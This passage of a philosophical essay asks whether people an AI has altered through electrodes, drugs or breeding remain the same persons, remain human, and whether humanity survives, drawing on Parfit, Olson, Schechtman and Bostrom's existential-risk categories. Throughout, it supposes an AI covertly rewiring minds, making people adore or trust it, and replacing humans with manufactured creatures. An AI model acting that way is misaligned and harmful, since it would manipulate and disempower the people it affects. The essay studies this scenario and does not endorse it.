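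Someone could resist this by holding that there is a sharp boundary nobody can detect, perhaps because each person has a soul that is either present or absent. But they would have to accept a difference between life and death that leaves no trace in anybody's body or behaviour. If Parfit is right, an AI could alter people to a point where there is no answer to whether they survived. What would matter is how much of their psychology remained, and both women in the example have equally little.

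Parfit also imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Afraid that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to, because he regards his ideals as essential to him. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might reasonably believe that the older man could not release her from a promise to the younger one.

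A man who expected an AI to rewire him might ask his wife for a similar promise, to ignore any later statement that he was happy. Parfit's story makes it plausible that she should keep the promise, but Tobia found that people's support for this view depends partly on politics. He gave half of another 140 participants a reversed version of the story, in which the young man wanted to keep the land and the older one wanted to give it away. Participants who read this version were more inclined to treat the two as one person who could change his mind. An AI that had altered the husband would also probably have altered the wife, so she might not keep the promise.

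The American philosopher Eric Olson rejects the psychological approach. In *The Human Animal* (1997) he argued that each of us is a living organism and survives as long as that organism is alive, even if the mind does not. He points out that a human animal is sitting in your chair. It has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. You are also thinking in that chair, so unless two thinkers there have the same thoughts, you are the animal.

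Defenders of the psychological view reply that a person and an animal can share one body without being the same thing, as a statue and its clay share a shape. Flattening the clay destroys the statue but not the clay. Olson can answer that a statue and its clay do not think, so the comparison does not explain how one brain could belong to two thinkers.

On Olson's view, everyone the AI has altered still exists, however quickly and deeply it altered them. But his view is harder to accept in some other cases. If surgeons moved your cerebrum, the part of the brain that does most of your thinking, into another head, your memories and character would go with it, but Olson would say that you had stayed behind. Most people's first reaction is that you would go with your cerebrum. Olson can allow that you might care more about the person who received it than about the one left behind.

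The philosopher Bernard Williams (1970) showed that people's intuitions about whether they would survive such a change depend on how it is described. Suppose a captor says that he will torture you tomorrow, after replacing your memories and character with someone else's. Most people would still be terrified, which suggests they expect to be the one who feels the pain. But if he describes the same procedure as two people exchanging bodies, many would expect to move with their memories into the other body. Similarly, suppose an AI tells a man that on Monday it will make him adore it, and that on Tuesday he will have an agonising kidney stone. He would probably dread the kidney stone, even if he also thought that losing his own values would be like dying.

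Marya Schechtman's narrative theory, set out in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), concerns which experiences, actions and traits belong to a person, rather than what makes somebody at one time identical to somebody at another. She argued that people make these things their own by fitting them into the story of a life. They need not write the story down or think about it often, but they must be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it must fit the basic facts.

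On this view, a woman in permanent bliss may lose her identity without losing any memories, because she has stopped following her own life, while a woman with new values might keep hers. Religious converts often describe their old opinions accurately and explain how they came to abandon them. But the altered woman's explanation also has to be true. If she thinks she came to trust the AI by watching it cure diseases, when it actually changed her brain in her sleep, her story is wrong about its most important event. Whether the AI hid the change therefore matters more than how quickly it made it. Someone who knows that an AI rewired her last Tuesday can tell a true story about it, but a man whom an AI has changed gradually over 30 years may believe that he simply mellowed.

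The table applies each view to three survivors, on the assumption that their bodies stay alive and that they keep most of their memories.

| Alteration | Psychological continuity, sudden change | Psychological continuity, gradual change | Olson's bodily view | Narrative view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made blissful | Probably the same person at first, but with few plans carried forward | Same person, more and more weakly connected | Same person | Doubtful, if she no longer follows her own life |
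| Made docile | Same person, if her beliefs and most of her desires remain | Same person | Same person | Same person, if she can truthfully explain the change |
| Given new values | Doubtful, because so many beliefs, desires and intentions change at once | Same person, but weakly connected | Same person | Depends on whether she knows what happened |

Olson's answers rest mainly on an argument, so anyone who rejects them has to say which step is wrong, not just that the altered woman seems like a stranger. Parfit's spectrum is also an argument, although it relies on intuitions about the two ends that few people dispute. The nobleman and the transplant cases depend much more on immediate reactions that Tobia's experiments make less trustworthy.

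Whether the altered are the same people need not affect how bad the alteration is. Olson, who holds that a person would survive being rewired, could still agree that she would have good reason to dread it as much as dying. Greenblatt can count some rewired people as dead without choosing a theory of identity, because part of his test is how they would have regarded the change.

### Whether the survivor is human

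A survivor could be a different person after the alteration and still be human, just as a newborn baby is a new person and human. Biologists define species in several ways, but becoming happy doesn't change an adult's species. According to one common definition, a species is a group whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. A man made content by an electrode in his head still belongs to the human species by this definition.

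Docile descendants would probably also pass the interbreeding test for belonging to the human species. After thousands of years of selective breeding, dogs can still produce fertile puppies with wolves, and many biologists classify dogs and wolves as one species. An AI could make its docile population unable to have children with unaltered humans, for instance by rearranging their chromosomes, but it could make them docile without doing so.

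Manufactured creatures are harder to classify. The philosopher David Hull argued in 1978 that a species is more like a family than a type of thing, because its members belong to it by descent. On this view, animals exactly like dodos that evolved on another planet would not be dodos, and a creature that an AI designed from scratch would not be human even if no doctor could tell the difference. If the AI began with human cells and edited their genes, the creature would have human ancestors and might count as human. The corgi-like beings in *AI 2027* may or may not be human by this standard, because the story does not explain how the AI made them.

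Many people use "human" to mean more than a member of the species. In 2006 the psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two groups of traits that people associate with being human. People think that traits such as self-control, rationality and moral sense separate humans from other animals, and that traits such as warmth, curiosity, individuality and depth of feeling separate them from machines. Engineered contentment could damage either group. A blissful woman who neglects herself has lost much of what distinguishes her from an animal. A polite, sensible man who no longer takes initiative or minds anything has kept most of those traits but has become more like a machine.

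Francis Fukuyama made a similar complaint in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) about the people in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth and give them a drug called soma. They are healthy and happy, but in his view they have stopped being human because they no longer struggle, aspire, love or make hard moral choices.

Using these capacities as a test of who is human would exclude some people alive now. Babies make no moral choices, and people with advanced dementia may lose most of the abilities on Haslam's list, yet hardly anyone concludes that they are not human. Regimes that have classified people as less than human have used the label to justify abusing them. An observer who decided that altered survivors were no longer human would find it easier to neglect them or switch off the machines that kept them alive.

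It is safer to use the biological meaning of "human" when deciding who deserves protection, and to speak of lost capacities when describing what the AI has taken. The reason is how people tend to treat those they classify as outsiders, not an intuition about the essence of humanity. Biology settles whether altered adults are human and nearly settles it for their descendants. For manufactured creatures, the answer depends on whether Hull was right about descent, which is partly a decision about how to use the word "human".

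### Whether humanity has survived

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. He divided existential catastrophes into four classes. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that anyone could achieve. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches that maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and permanently flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them.

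The usual scenario of engineered contentment fits flawed realisation best. It is not extinction, because people are alive, and it is not stagnation, because the AI has or soon will have extremely advanced technology. But if an AI cared only about keeping people placid and developed nothing further, it would cause permanent stagnation. If humanity had already reached technological maturity under AIs that served people well, and one of those AIs altered everyone a thousand years later, that would be subsequent ruination.

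Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include AIs. By his definition, a future in which every human was permanently sedated might therefore not be a catastrophe if the AIs built something wonderful. A future in which eight billion people lived unaltered in a pleasant reserve would still be a catastrophe if the AI wasted the rest of the resources it could reach.

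The classification also depends on what counts as desirable, which Bostrom left open. A hedonist would object less to the electrodes than to the AI using them on only eight billion people. If the AI filled the galaxies with blissful minds, she might call it the best possible future. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord considered worlds whose inhabitants want to keep them, even though they are far worse than they could have been. Engineered contentment would be an unusual example, because hardly anyone would have wanted it until the AI made them want it.

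On a simpler view, humanity is the human species and survives as long as humans do. An altered population that ate, slept, had children and lasted a million years would then have survived, as a conquered people does. Its condition might be terrible, but it would be oppression rather than extinction. An advantage of this view is that nobody has to decide which human lives are good enough to count. It also fits ordinary speech, since people don't say that a parrot species has died out when all the remaining birds live in cages.

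The International Union for Conservation of Nature, however, has a separate category, "extinct in the wild", for species that survive only in captivity or outside their natural range. Przewalski's horse was once in this category. Zoos kept the species going from a handful of animals, and in the 1990s conservationists began releasing some of their descendants in Mongolia. Survival in captivity was valuable mainly because it preserved the possibility of a free population.

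If an AI altered humans with electrodes or drugs, their children would still be born with ordinary human brains, and the AI would have to alter each generation again. If it stopped, people much like those alive today could reappear within about 20 years, provided somebody raised them. On the species view, humanity would clearly have survived. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss of potential, so if the AI might fail or change its mind, some of humanity's potential would remain.

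Descendants whom an AI had bred or edited to be docile would find it much harder to recover. Dingoes have lived wild in Australia for more than 3,000 years and have not turned back into wolves. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is a closer comparison. The last known one died in Poland in 1627, and biologists call the aurochs extinct, although more than a billion domestic cattle are alive today. By the same usage, humanity could go extinct through 300 years of breeding in which nobody died early. A defender of the species view can correctly reply that calling the aurochs extinct is a convention, since the line of descent from aurochs to cattle was never broken. But this shows that an unbroken line of descent can preserve very little of what people hope will last.

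Unlike the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, humans have opinions about what their descendants should be like. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in a book critical of existential risk studies, argues that those who commit genocide seek to remake the human condition permanently, by eliminating some ways of being human and imposing a new one. It asks why Bostrom did not include this in his philosophy, since it fits his definition of existential risk. If that is right, counting survivors would poorly measure what an AI destroyed by altering everyone, even if its methods were gentle and the survivors were grateful.

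If an AI kills everyone and manufactures contented creatures, humanity is extinct on the species view, unless the creatures have human ancestors. But intelligent life from Earth continues, so under Bostrom's definition the question is again whether its future is good. No theory of personal identity would count the creatures as the people who died, since they have neither those people's bodies nor their memories.

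If an AI made an unaltered working copy of someone from one of the stored brain scans in *AI 2027*, Parfit would say the copy preserved what matters about as well as ordinary survival does. Olson would say the copy was a new being and the original had died. If Parfit is right, an AI that killed a man and kept an accurate scan might have preserved more of what mattered to him than one that left his body alive and replaced his values.
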